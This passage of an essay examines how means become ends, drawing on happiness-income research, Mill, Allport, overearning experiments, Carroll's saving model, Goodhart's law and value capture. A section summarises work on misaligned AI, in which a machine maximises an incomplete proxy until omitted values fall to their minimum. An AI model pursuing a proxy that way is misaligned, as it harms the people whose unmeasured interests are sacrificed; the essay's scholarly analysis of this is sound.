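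The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published the study in 2010. According to *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), it used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of people in the United States in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked them yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during a lot of the previous day. Average emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, while people's overall evaluation of their lives kept rising above that income. The famous $75,000 figure was the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

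Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a finer measure. He asked 33,391 employed American adults, on their smartphones at random moments, how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". He found no levelling off in their 1,725,994 reports. Well-being rose in a straight line with the *logarithm* of income, so equal percentage increases in income went with equal increases in well-being. For example, the difference in well-being between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was the same as between households on $60,000 and $180,000. The slope was nearly the same for incomes up to $80,000 (0.109) and above $80,000 (0.110).

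Killingsworth suggested that the yes-or-no questions had hidden the rise. In the earlier studies that found a plateau, more than 70 per cent of responses from even the poorest group had the best possible score for positive feelings, so richer people had little room to score higher. But his own sample was not representative. About 91 per cent of participants had household incomes below $200,000 and only 1.2 per cent had more than $500,000, so it provides very little evidence about the rich, who are the people Aristotle was worried about.

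Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. They found that well-being did flatten above $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, and among the happiest 30 per cent it became steeper. The researchers suggest that money may not be able to relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and depression.

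Even this limited plateau is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three researchers took their threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at $100,000. When he reanalysed the data without these assumptions, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. He thinks any plateau among unhappy people may begin only above $200,000, where there are few observations.

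Other data are mixed. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that people's evaluations of their lives always improve as income rises, though by smaller and smaller amounts. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American and German surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

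Where income and happiness are related, the relationship is weak. In the smartphone data, the correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Median happiness differed by about five points out of a hundred between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000. Killingsworth and colleagues note that, in the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

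These studies compare people with different incomes, so they do not show how a pay rise would affect any one person. Part of the association may come from status. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and reported that only relative income improved positive emotions, though both relative and absolute income reduced negative ones. If the same is true elsewhere, raising everybody's income would do less good than the American figures suggest.

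Killingsworth also found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted statistically for 74 per cent of the link between income and well-being, which fits the idea that money is useful mainly as a means to security and freedom. Participants who equated money with success were less happy on average, and he found no income at which this attitude went with greater happiness. Treating money as a measure of success is different from wanting it for its own sake, so this finding does not necessarily count against Martin.

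### What a logarithm implies

An income of $250,000 is about four doublings above $15,000. If the five-point difference is spread evenly across those doublings, each one is associated with about 1.2 more points of happiness. An extra $10,000 a year is then associated with 0.7 more points for a household earning $20,000, but only 0.017 for a household earning $1 million.

Taken literally, a logarithmic relation has no stopping point. Someone who wanted money only to feel better would always have some reason to get more, as Otto did when his logs were free. Premise 2 would be false for her, and so would Aristotle's claim that too much of a useful thing is harmful or pointless.

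The relation can't hold forever, because the scale stops at 100. But a person who starts at 65 on an income of $100,000 would need about 29 more doublings to reach 100, and by then her income would be more than $50 trillion a year. In practice, the top of the scale doesn't limit how much money she could use.

Aristotle could reply that the surveys measure the wrong end. He thought money should serve a life of virtuous activity, and a person can feel slightly better every year without living any better in that sense. This is a fair reply, so the happiness data can't refute his view, and they couldn't have confirmed it even if the plateau at $75,000 had been real.

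Ruth does not need a plateau to have a reason to stop. Suppose that she earns in dollars, that each doubling of her income adds 1.2 points, and that every extra $10,000 a year takes away 0.1 points in lost evenings. She should stop at about $173,000, where the gain from another $10,000 has fallen to 0.1 points. If the lost evenings matter twice as much to her, she should stop at half that income. As with Nora's firewood, the amount depends on both the curve and the cost.

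The calculation changes for a trader who wants money only for what it does for her, but whose income rises by 10 per cent with every round of buying and selling. Each dollar does her less good than the last, but each round brings in more dollars. On a logarithmic curve the two effects cancel out exactly, so every round adds about 0.17 points. If every round also takes the same effort, she has as much reason to begin the twenty-sixth as the first.

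## How people come to want a means for itself

Martin may once have been like Ruth. Suppose he took his job at twenty to pay the rent. Thirty years later, he has no debts and more savings than he plans to spend, yet he still works most evenings. He may have come to want money for its own sake. He may also be working from habit, as some people keep waking at six after they retire. Or he may still want money only for what it buys and have misjudged how much he needs.

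The four-step argument applies only if Martin now wants the money for its own sake. He would behave the same way if he had miscalculated how much he needed or were working from habit, but an accountant could help tell these cases apart by showing him that he already has twice what his plans require. If he had miscalculated, he would cut his hours. If he were working from habit, he would agree that the extra money served no purpose. He might still come to work the next evening, but he wouldn't miss the wages if the office closed. If he wanted the money itself, he wouldn't see why his plans were relevant.

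### Association

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), explains by association how people come to want a means for itself. When two things regularly occur together, people come to feel about one as they feel about the other. For example, a clerk is paid every Friday and has a good dinner that night, and after some years the pay pleases him before he has thought about dinner. Mill says that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". Yet people often want to possess it more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade.

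Mill thinks that power and fame become ends in the same way, because they help people get almost everything else they want. Power and fame also seem to give some immediate pleasure of their own. Someone might enjoy applause, for example, the first time he hears it. People enjoy having money only after they learn what it is for, so money is the clearest case of association.

Mill describes a means that people value as an end, but his evidence is thin. He says that only practised self-observation, aided by observation of others, can settle what people desire for itself. But a man who has worked overtime for thirty years may find it hard to tell, by observing himself, whether he does it out of love or habit.

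### Functional autonomy

Association also explains how an attachment begins better than it explains why the attachment lasts. A dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell soon stops if food never follows. By the same logic, a miser who never spends his savings should gradually lose interest in them. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives often grow out of earlier needs but no longer depend on them. He called such motives *functionally autonomous*. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea even more after he has become a wealthy banker.

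Allport supports such everyday stories with experiments, many of them on rats. Rats that had learned a task because they were hungry often kept doing it when they were full. Others, trained to follow a long and difficult path, kept using it for a time after they had learned a short and easy one. In another study, rats were made to scratch by putting collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on their ears. A month later the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching a great deal.

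These are better examples of habit than of ends, since nothing suggests the rats would have missed the long path if someone had closed it. Allport's human cases also include phobias and alcoholism. A man terrified of locomotives does not value avoiding them for its own sake, and he might pay a doctor to rid him of the fear. Functional autonomy therefore covers more than ends. It requires only that a motive has outlived its purpose, and people can wish to be rid of such a motive. The ex-sailor's case is more convincing, because he could afford many other pleasures and still wants to be at sea.

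The psychologist William McDougall objected that if using a means could turn it into a motive, people's most practised skills should drive them hardest. Yet people mostly walk, talk and get dressed for some further purpose. Allport replied that a skill drives people only while they are still perfecting it. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but once walking is automatic he walks to get somewhere. Someone who wants to perfect a craft never finishes, so that motive lasts.

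If Allport is right, the four-step argument may have the order of events backwards. Aristotle holds that a means loses its limit when someone makes it an end. Allport holds instead that a pursuit lasts as an end only if nobody can complete it, so people drop the pursuits that have a limit. The pursuit of money would easily last, because no sum completes it. But Allport's account does not fit all of his own examples. The ex-sailor is not trying to perfect anything, and Allport admits in a footnote that some people seem to like walking or talking for its own sake. Having no limit may therefore help a motive last without being necessary for it.

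### Rules that outlive their purpose

A rule of thumb saves people a calculation. Suppose a woman who grew up poor learned never to turn down an extra shift. At nineteen she nearly always needed the money, so following the rule was usually the right choice. At fifty she owns her house and has a good pension, but she still says yes whenever the manager rings. She could do this without loving money. Simmel's point that people work best when they concentrate on the next step helps to explain why she has never reconsidered.

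Mill allows for such cases by separating will from desire. A person first does something because she wants its results, and may then go on doing it from habit after she has stopped wanting them. He adds that a thing's being the result of habit is no reason to presume that it is good in itself.

A rule can still become an end. If the woman came to admire hard work, she might feel ashamed to refuse a shift she did not need, and reminding her about the house and the pension would not change her mind. But then she would want to be hard-working and might not care much about the money.

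### Points for ice cream

In laboratory experiments, where they could control what the rewards were worth, the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and several colleagues have tried to get people to want a means for itself. Their paper *Medium Maximization* (2003) defines a *medium* as a token, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want.

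AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, a summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which one group of students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or for seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. A second group could earn 60 points in six minutes or 100 points in seven. The experimenters told them that 50 to 99 points would get them the vanilla and 100 points the pistachio, so they had the same choice as the first group. But more than half chose the longer task and exchanged their points for pistachio. Three other experiments in the paper had similar results.

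The points made the last minute look unusually productive, since the first six minutes brought 10 points each and the seventh brought 40. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They also describe an illusion of certainty, when people are sure of getting the medium but not of what it will get them, and an illusion of linearity, when diminishing returns look constant. If every hour of work earns 10 points, and the first 10 points buy eight cinema tickets, the next 10 buy four and the next 10 buy two, then the third hour earns a quarter as many tickets as the first but the same number of points. If Nora had counted points instead of warmth, she could have missed the diminishing returns that gave her a reason to stop at 23 logs.

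The points were still a means, because they were worthless apart from the ice cream and the students traded them for it. Some students may have guessed, sensibly, that pistachio was better because it required more points. The others miscalculated by comparing points instead of ice creams.

Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite this experiment alongside evidence that people respond to the nominal size of a wage even when its buying power stays the same. If Ruth's pay and all prices rise by 5 per cent, she is mistaken to think she is better off. But if Martin gets the same raise and wants the pounds themselves, he is not mistaken, because he has 5 per cent more of what he wants.

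### More chocolate than they could eat

Outside the laboratory, it is difficult to say when someone has earned too much, because they may be saving for old age or for their children. Hsee, Zhang, Cai and Zhang (2013) devised a small experiment to avoid this problem, which they reported in *Overearning*. According to *Why You're Working Too Hard*, an article from Hsee's business school, Chicago Booth, they deliberately made the task artificial to remove the normal reasons for earning more.

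Participants sat at a computer and earned chocolates by listening to a harsh noise. "High earners" had to listen fewer times for each chocolate than "low earners". In a second, five-minute phase, participants could eat what they had earned. According to a post in *Mindless accumulation*, an online forum thread, they knew in advance that they would forfeit anything left over.

According to HuffPost, high earners on average predicted that they could eat 3.75 chocolates, earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Low earners earned fewer than they had predicted they could eat. Both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time.

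The high earners misjudged their appetites by only about half a chocolate, but they earned seven more than they had predicted they could eat. They also probably did not value the chocolates as possessions, since they were about to lose the surplus. *Overearning* attributes the result to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until one feels tired rather than until one has enough. The equal listening times fit this explanation, because how tired people get depends on the noise, not on how many chocolates they earn by listening to it.

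This is a habit, or a rule of thumb, that people follow without considering the end. It works well for someone who can barely earn enough to eat, and goes wrong only when earning becomes easy. It also shows a limit to premise 1, that people want a means in the amount the end requires. The high earners may well have *wanted* only four chocolates, but that did not determine when they stopped working.

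Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Attempts to replicate Hsee's other work have had varied results. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed replication of a study of how people predict their own happiness. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract, reports a successful replication, with 403 participants, of the finding that people who judge two options separately sometimes prefer the one that offers less.

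### Why the rich go on saving

Some people accumulate money for decades, far longer than the minutes a laboratory study lasts. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) first considers the standard economic explanation, the *life cycle model*, in which people save mainly to pay for their own later spending. The model can match the savings of a typical American household. But in Carroll's simulations, even very patient people who also saved as a precaution ended up with far less, relative to income, than the richest 1 per cent have.

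The rich also do not spend their savings in old age. In four American surveys between 1983 and 1995, Carroll found no noticeable fall in the wealth of the top 1 per cent after age 65. Someone who wanted to use up her money before she died could buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Households over 65 held on average about 55 per cent of their wealth, including their homes, in annuity-like forms such as state pensions, but the richest 1 per cent held only 10 per cent. Carroll allows that this evidence is not conclusive, because annuity markets work imperfectly and a rich person might keep cash for a very expensive illness.

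The rich do not seem to save mainly for their children, since those without children do not seem to save less. Carroll found that almost none of the wealthy old people without children said they had spent more than their income that year, compared with 23 per cent of those with children. These groups were small, but estate records are consistent with the survey. Among Americans who died in 1982 and whose estates paid tax, people with and without children left almost the same average wealth. Only 2 per cent of 652 very rich households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason for saving.

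Carroll therefore proposes a model in which people value both what they spend and what they keep. In his worked example, spending *c* is worth −1/*c*, which rises towards a ceiling of zero, while keeping *w* is worth ln(1 + *w*), which has no ceiling. An extra unit of spending adds 1/*c*², and an extra unit of wealth kept adds 1/(1 + *w*). People do best by dividing their money so that these are equal. If one unit is a million dollars, they divide it as follows:

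| Lifetime wealth ($ million) | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

Everybody in the table has the same preferences. The person with $1 million saves nothing because spending still matters more to her, while the person with $109 million keeps nearly everything because further spending would hardly improve her life. A huge fortune is therefore not evidence of an obsession, since Carroll concludes that even a modest love of wealth can explain enormous accumulation if it fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending.

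A wealthy person's saving does not show that he wants money as an end. Carroll says that status, power, philanthropy and treating money as a score would all lead to almost the same saving as loving wealth for itself. His evidence counts against some explanations, such as providing for heirs, but does not settle which of the others is right. He quotes a historian's account of two magnates, William Boyce Thompson and Andrew Carnegie, who each promised himself that he would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. They could have done so from habit, for power or for the money itself.

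Later research mostly supports the model's usefulness. Francis (2008) simulated an economy of people who valued wealth for itself and reproduced much of the concentration of wealth in the United States, as well as continued saving after retirement. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* uses a similar model to explain why households with and without children save alike. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, found that such preferences would lower interest rates and make consumption more unequal. But these models assume a desire for wealth and work out what would follow, so they show that the assumption fits the facts, though other assumptions may fit them too.

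Kaplow's *Utility from Accumulation* deals with the many people who leave money to charity when they die. A Jotwell review of the paper notes that giving the money earlier would have earned them an income tax deduction and let them enjoy having given it. The delay would be hard to explain if they had been accumulating only to help others. It suggests that they wanted to hold the money in the meantime, perhaps for its own sake or in case they needed it. The review adds that Kaplow did not try to measure how much people value accumulation itself.

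### Is the change a mistake?

Mill thinks that wanting money for its own sake need not be a mistake, because people who want it this way want it as a part of their happiness, just as they want music or health. He is glad that people can acquire such desires, since life would offer few sources of happiness if we could enjoy only what we wanted from the start. The opposing view is that money is valuable only for what it buys, so it is a mistake to want more than one could ever use.

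In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore mocks Mill's position. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asks how actual coins could be part of a pleasant feeling. Mill could answer that he meant the pleasure of knowing one has the coins, since he also calls such things "sources of pleasure". But if this pleasure is all the miser wants, his money is still a means to it, and a convincing false bank statement would satisfy him just as well. If he would refuse the false statement, as most misers surely would, he wants something besides pleasure.

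Moore's other objection, which is more important here, is that Mill confuses what people desire with what is desirable. Mill believes the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so a miser's love of money would be evidence that money is desirable as an end. Yet Mill has just said that money's worth is "solely that of the things which it will buy".

Desmond, a retired joiner, is a test case for both views. At sixteen he learned to cut dovetail joints because a furniture maker paid more to people who could. He now has a pension and all the furniture he needs, but he still spends his mornings cutting dovetails and gives the boxes to neighbours who don't need any more. He resembles one of Allport's own examples, a workman who cannot bear to do a careless job even when high standards lose him money.

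Mill's view easily explains Desmond's case, since his skill was once a means to wages and now makes him happy. The borrowed-worth view seems to imply that he is making a mistake, because the wages have stopped and nobody needs the boxes. That is very hard to believe, since Desmond knows that nobody will pay him.

A defender of the borrowed-worth view could reply that the skill was always worth something apart from the wages. It takes judgement and close attention, and Desmond discovered this only because someone paid him to learn the skill. Money, as Simmel observed, has no such qualities. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that wanting a means beyond its use is always a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the means is worth wanting apart from its use, not on how the person first came to want it.

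In another of Allport's examples, a mother may at first look after her baby only because she fears the law or her neighbours' opinion, but later come to love the child, even if the child brings her nothing but trouble. In this case, it would be a mistake to keep treating the child as a means.

Mill has the opposite difficulty, because he has no reason to think Desmond's end better than Martin's if the two are equally happy and do equally little harm. He could still say that one of them was wrong about what would make him happy, since he describes the lover of money as someone who is happy in possessing it "or thinks he would be". But that criticism doesn't apply to Martin if he really is happy.

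The change from means to end is therefore not an error in itself. A person does make an error if he hasn't noticed the change and still believes he is saving for something else, because he is then wrong by his own standards. If Martin knows what he is doing, the question remains whether money is worth anything apart from its use, and on that question the borrowed-worth view is more persuasive than Mill's. Desmond could talk for an hour about what is good in a well-cut joint, but Martin could say only that he had more money than last year. Martin might reply that he doesn't need a reason to like having money, and the psychology of how he came to like it would not prove him wrong.

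### Making room for other ends

Desmond's new end is also less likely than Martin's to take over his life. When he worked for wages, an order for six drawers set the number of joints he had to cut. No order sets it now, so in one sense the limit has gone, as the four-step argument implies. But he does not want ever more joints. Like the woman out for a walk, he already has what he wants while he is at his bench each morning.

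Joinery could still crowd out the rest of Desmond's life. Allport mentions Louis Pasteur, who forgot about food, sleep and his family for long periods while he worked, and a businessman who works himself into ill health long after he is financially secure. If Desmond stayed at his bench until midnight and stopped visiting his sister, he would have the same problem, even though joinery is a better thing to love than money.

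A love of money also doesn't always crowd out other ends. In Carroll's example, the person who keeps 91 per cent of her wealth still spends ten times as much as the person who keeps none. But people in Carroll's model start with their wealth, so it leaves out the evenings Martin spends earning his.

Mill approves of the love of money, power and fame only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, whereas he wants people to love virtue as strongly as they can. The limit on loving money comes from its effects on other people, not from the desire itself, so a person who cared about nothing else would have no reason of his own to respect it. Desmond puts down his chisel when his sister rings because he also wants to talk to her, so he does not need Mill's rule to make him stop.

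## When a measure replaces what it measures

Nora's logs cause the warmth she wants, while the thermometer on her wall only indicates it. She could get a reading of 30 degrees by holding a match under the bulb, and the cabin would stay as cold as before. If she pursued the reading instead of the warmth, the reading would be a *proxy*.

A drug improves health, while the step count on a fitness tracker only indicates it. Walking improves fitness, so it is a means, but the count also rises when the wearer shakes her wrist. Schools likewise use test scores as a proxy for education, and universities use citation counts as one for good research.

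Means and proxies are both valuable because of an end, and that end can also limit how much of them we want. If Nora is comfortable at 20 degrees, she wants enough logs to keep the cabin at 20 and a thermometer that reads 20. A neighbour who loved high readings for their own sake would have no reason to stop at 20.

But a proxy can also lose all connection with the end. Otto's logs would still heat his cabin if he burned them, and Martin's money could still pay somebody's rent. The neighbour with the match has a number that is useless to anyone who wants to be warm, even as information.

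### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now call this *Goodhart's law*.

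One reason a measure can fail is that people cheat when they are rewarded for high scores. Someone paid for high temperature readings, for example, might hold a match under the thermometer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that a measure can fail even when nobody cheats. The paper treats a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, and examines what happens when someone accepts only the options with very high scores.

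If a university tests a thousand applicants and turns away only the hundred with the lowest scores, small errors in the test hardly matter. If it admits only the highest scorer, it will probably get someone who was lucky as well as able, because luck helps produce the top score. The more selective the university is, the more its choices reflect errors in the test as well as ability.

How much harm this does depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider errors that follow a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They calculate that even if the correlation between score and ability is 0.99, admitting less than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 49 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve instead and the correlation is 0.99, by their formula the university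 could select roughly one applicant in fifty billion before the top scores stopped reflecting ability.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* version, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal fades at the top but the goal keeps improving. This happens with bell curves. If ability and errors are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, raising an already very high pass mark by one point still raises the average ability of those who pass by about 0.8 points.

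They also construct a strong case of Goodhart's law, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal's value is lowest. An exam would be like this if the weakest candidates cheated the most. Raising the pass mark would then push the average ability of those who pass towards the lowest possible level. Goodhart's law therefore holds for only some measures, and people who rely on a measure seldom know how its largest errors behave.

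### Arithmetic and music

The university in this example only chooses among applicants and doesn't change their abilities. People who pursue a measure usually change things too, which uses up time and money. Heavy pursuit of a proxy can therefore also do harm this way, even if the proxy contains no errors.

Suppose a school has ten hours a week to divide between arithmetic and music. With *a* hours of arithmetic and *b* hours of music, the true value of the timetable is ln *a* + ln *b*, so both subjects have diminishing returns. The district tests only arithmetic, and the school uses *a* as a proxy for the timetable's value. It starts with one hour of each subject and eight hours unused.

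| Hours of arithmetic (the proxy) | Hours of music | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Until the school reaches nine hours of arithmetic, it fills empty hours at no loss. After that, every extra minute of arithmetic replaces a minute of music, which is worth far more because so little music is left. The first eight extra hours of arithmetic raise the true value by 2.20, and the next 54 minutes wipe out that gain. Since ln *b* has no lowest value, the true value falls without bound as music approaches zero.

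Optimising the proxy used slack at first, then took time from what the proxy left out. A school that stopped at nine hours would have benefited from its test but still missed the best timetable, which is five hours of each, worth 3.22.

### A general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is common under certain assumptions. Like Aristotle, the paper begins with Midas, but it treats his wish as an incomplete description of what he wanted. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and tells a machine to maximise a measure that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is always better but always uses more of a limited stock of resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. In the long run, the machine raises the measure as high as it can, without regard to anything else.

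If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will therefore be at its lowest level. If the school still taught a minute of music, it could raise the proxy by spending that minute on arithmetic instead, so it would not have reached a final state.

This may not be a disaster, because the lowest level of some attributes may be quite tolerable. But a measure that leaves something out can eventually lead to any amount of harm if the lowest level of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is true of every such measure exactly when the set of feasible states above any given value is *compact*. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that value. The set is compact if every attribute has diminishing returns, the attributes contribute separately to both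 value and resource use, and the resources each attribute requires never become negligible.

One example of the model is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. In the simulation, total value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the measure includes. The numbers are invented, so the simulation shows how the model behaves and is not evidence about any actual website.

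The result assumes a machine that pursues only its measure, like Martin, for whom money is the only end. A head teacher who loved music would stop cutting it long before the last minute of it was gone, even if her school's funding depended on arithmetic. The result also assumes that resources are scarce. If the school day could expand forever, the school could keep adding arithmetic without cutting music.

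Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave every omitted attribute as it is, or the person could change the measure as circumstances change. For example, when the school reached nine hours of arithmetic and one of music, the district could start testing music instead. They show that combining the two remedies leads to the best achievable state, at least if the person always picks the right attributes to measure next.

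### When maximising a proxy is harmful

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the theorem about omitted attributes but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because it implies only that harm would be great if the lowest levels were low enough, and they may not be. It is also too strong, because no scale of value with a worst possible score can satisfy it, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

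A small change to the school example illustrates the first objection. Let the true value be ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*), so that having no music causes only a finite loss. The timetable with one hour of each subject is now worth 1.39, and ten hours of arithmetic with no music is worth 2.40. The school can maximise its proxy fully and still be better off than when it started, even though compactness holds.

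Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires every best achievable state to contain more than the minimum of something the proxy leaves out. The school meets this condition because its best timetable is still five hours of each subject, worth 3.58. Maximising the proxy therefore cannot lead to the best result, but it may still improve on the present state.

*Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that something the proxy leaves out is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The condition fails for the school that starts with one hour of each subject, but holds for a school that starts with three hours of each, because the three-hour timetable is worth 2.77 and no timetable without music is worth more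 than 2.40.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. But given that maximising drives the omitted attributes to their minimum, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the outcome will be bad. It is more useful as a practical test. For example, a head teacher can ask whether she would rather keep the present timetable or have the best possible one with no music, and she can answer without scoring either.

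Under the same analysis, maximising a proxy does no harm in some cases. The omitted attributes may have a tolerable minimum, as in the revised example, or the proxy and the true value may be highest in the same state. If an hour of arithmetic were always worth twice as much as an hour of music, the best timetable would be ten hours of arithmetic, and a school maximising scores on a test that ignored music would choose it. The theorems also concern the long run, so a proxy may do only good for as long as anyone uses it.

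Even a harmful proxy may be the best choice available. In the revised example, maximising arithmetic leaves the school 1.19 short of the best timetable. If working out the true value of music and teaching accordingly would lose the school more than 1.19, the school would do better to follow the crude measure.

Neth doubts that changing the proxy is a complete remedy, because it requires people to measure the things they left out because they were hard to measure. He prefers the modest rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This is sensible, but it requires someone to notice the decline. The effects of dropping music from the timetable might take ten years to appear, and by then people might not connect them with that change. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI systems, nobody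 can locate in advance the point where optimising starts to make things worse.

### Value capture

A head teacher may know that the test leaves out music. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people who stop using a measure and begin to live by it. Someone starts with values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. Her surroundings, often an institution, present a simpler and more explicit version, which comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life without her ever adapting it to herself. Nguyen calls this *value capture* and thinks it can also happen to groups.

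His main case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, students read about the schools, visited them and talked to people, and choosing often made them think about what they wanted from a career in law. The schools also differed in their aims. Some concentrated on academic research, others on corporate practice, and some existed partly to serve local communities that had few lawyers.

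The ranking depends mainly on the grades and admission-test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that gave places to promising local applicants with lower scores would slip down the list, and donations and applications would soon fall. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whose research Nguyen relies on, report that most schools have since abandoned their original missions and reorganised themselves around the ranking. Much the same happened to music in the school with ten hours.

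Nguyen distinguishes the administrators from the students. An administrator might hate the ranking and pursue it only because the school would otherwise lose money. The ranking is a means for her, so if someone guaranteed her the donations and the applicants, she could go back to the old mission the next day. But Espeland and Sauder found that a majority of prospective students in online discussions seemed to care about the ranking directly. These students assumed that the point of applying was to get into the "best" school and that the ranking determined which school that was. People who join such discussions may be unusually preoccupied with rankings, so the majority might be smaller among students in general.

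A person can use a ranking without being captured by it. A student who wants to campaign for immigration reform may need the influence that comes with a well-known school. She might consult the list but choose the twentieth school over the fifth because it would teach her more about campaigning. Nguyen does not count this as value capture, because she is still guided by her own aims and could drop the ranking if it stopped serving them. He admits that controlled use of a proxy can turn into capture over the years without anyone deciding that it should.

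### Captured by a limit

From the four-step argument, we might expect people captured by a measure to want more and more of it. Some do, such as a person who went on social media to meet people and now wants as many followers as possible. But a ranking has a top, so a student who gets into the first school on the list has nothing higher to aim for. The schools themselves, like Hobbes's villages, can go on competing without ever being secure, because only one of them can be first.

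Nguyen's other well-known example also includes a stopping point. A relative of his went on holiday to Europe with two friends who wore fitness trackers. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Presumably they could have gone to dinner after reaching it. Their mistake, if they made one, was to put the goal ahead of the opera and their friend. They took their stopping point from the tracker and had stopped asking whether it suited what they wanted from the holiday.

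Nguyen objects to value capture mainly because measures that suit an institution make poor personal values. An institution needs measures that many people in different places can apply in the same way, so it leaves out whatever takes local knowledge or personal experience to recognise. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He was much happier when he began to look for elegant climbs and tried to do them with control. Someone whose only aim was a higher grade would have treated the same misery as a reason to train harder.

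Nguyen grants that everyone gets values from outside, from parents, friends and teachers, and he doesn't think that choosing a value freely makes it suitable. A friend taught him to love jazz, but over the years he changed what he listened for, and she would have been disappointed if he hadn't. People can't adjust a step counter or a ranking formula in this way. They can only accept or reject it, and many accept it because it spares them the trouble of working out what they value.

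Numbers are also attractive because they are clear and easy to explain. The students who worked for points and ended up with pistachio ice cream responded to that clarity for only a few minutes and still wanted the ice cream, but people whose values have been captured may respond to it for years. In 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, Nguyen says he came to assume that success in philosophy meant publishing in highly ranked journals. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He became so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession.

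The book compares such measures with scores in games. A player who wants to win at cards pursues points as an end for an evening, even though they are worthless outside the game. Nguyen thinks this is good for her, because wanting the points gives her an absorbing struggle and she can forget them when the game is over. So it can be reasonable to want a worthless measure for its own sake. A philosopher will find it much harder to stop caring about a journal ranking, because he may lose his job if he ignores it.

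Neth offers his results as an explanation of why value capture is often bad. They explain the law schools well, because the schools pursued the ranking at the expense of what it omitted. They explain less about the couple on holiday, who were not maximising anything, or the climber, whose chosen scale may have been wrong for him. They also apply to people whose values have not been captured. An administrator who despised the ranking but maximised it under pressure would damage her school's mission as much as one who believed in the ranking.

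### The case for measures

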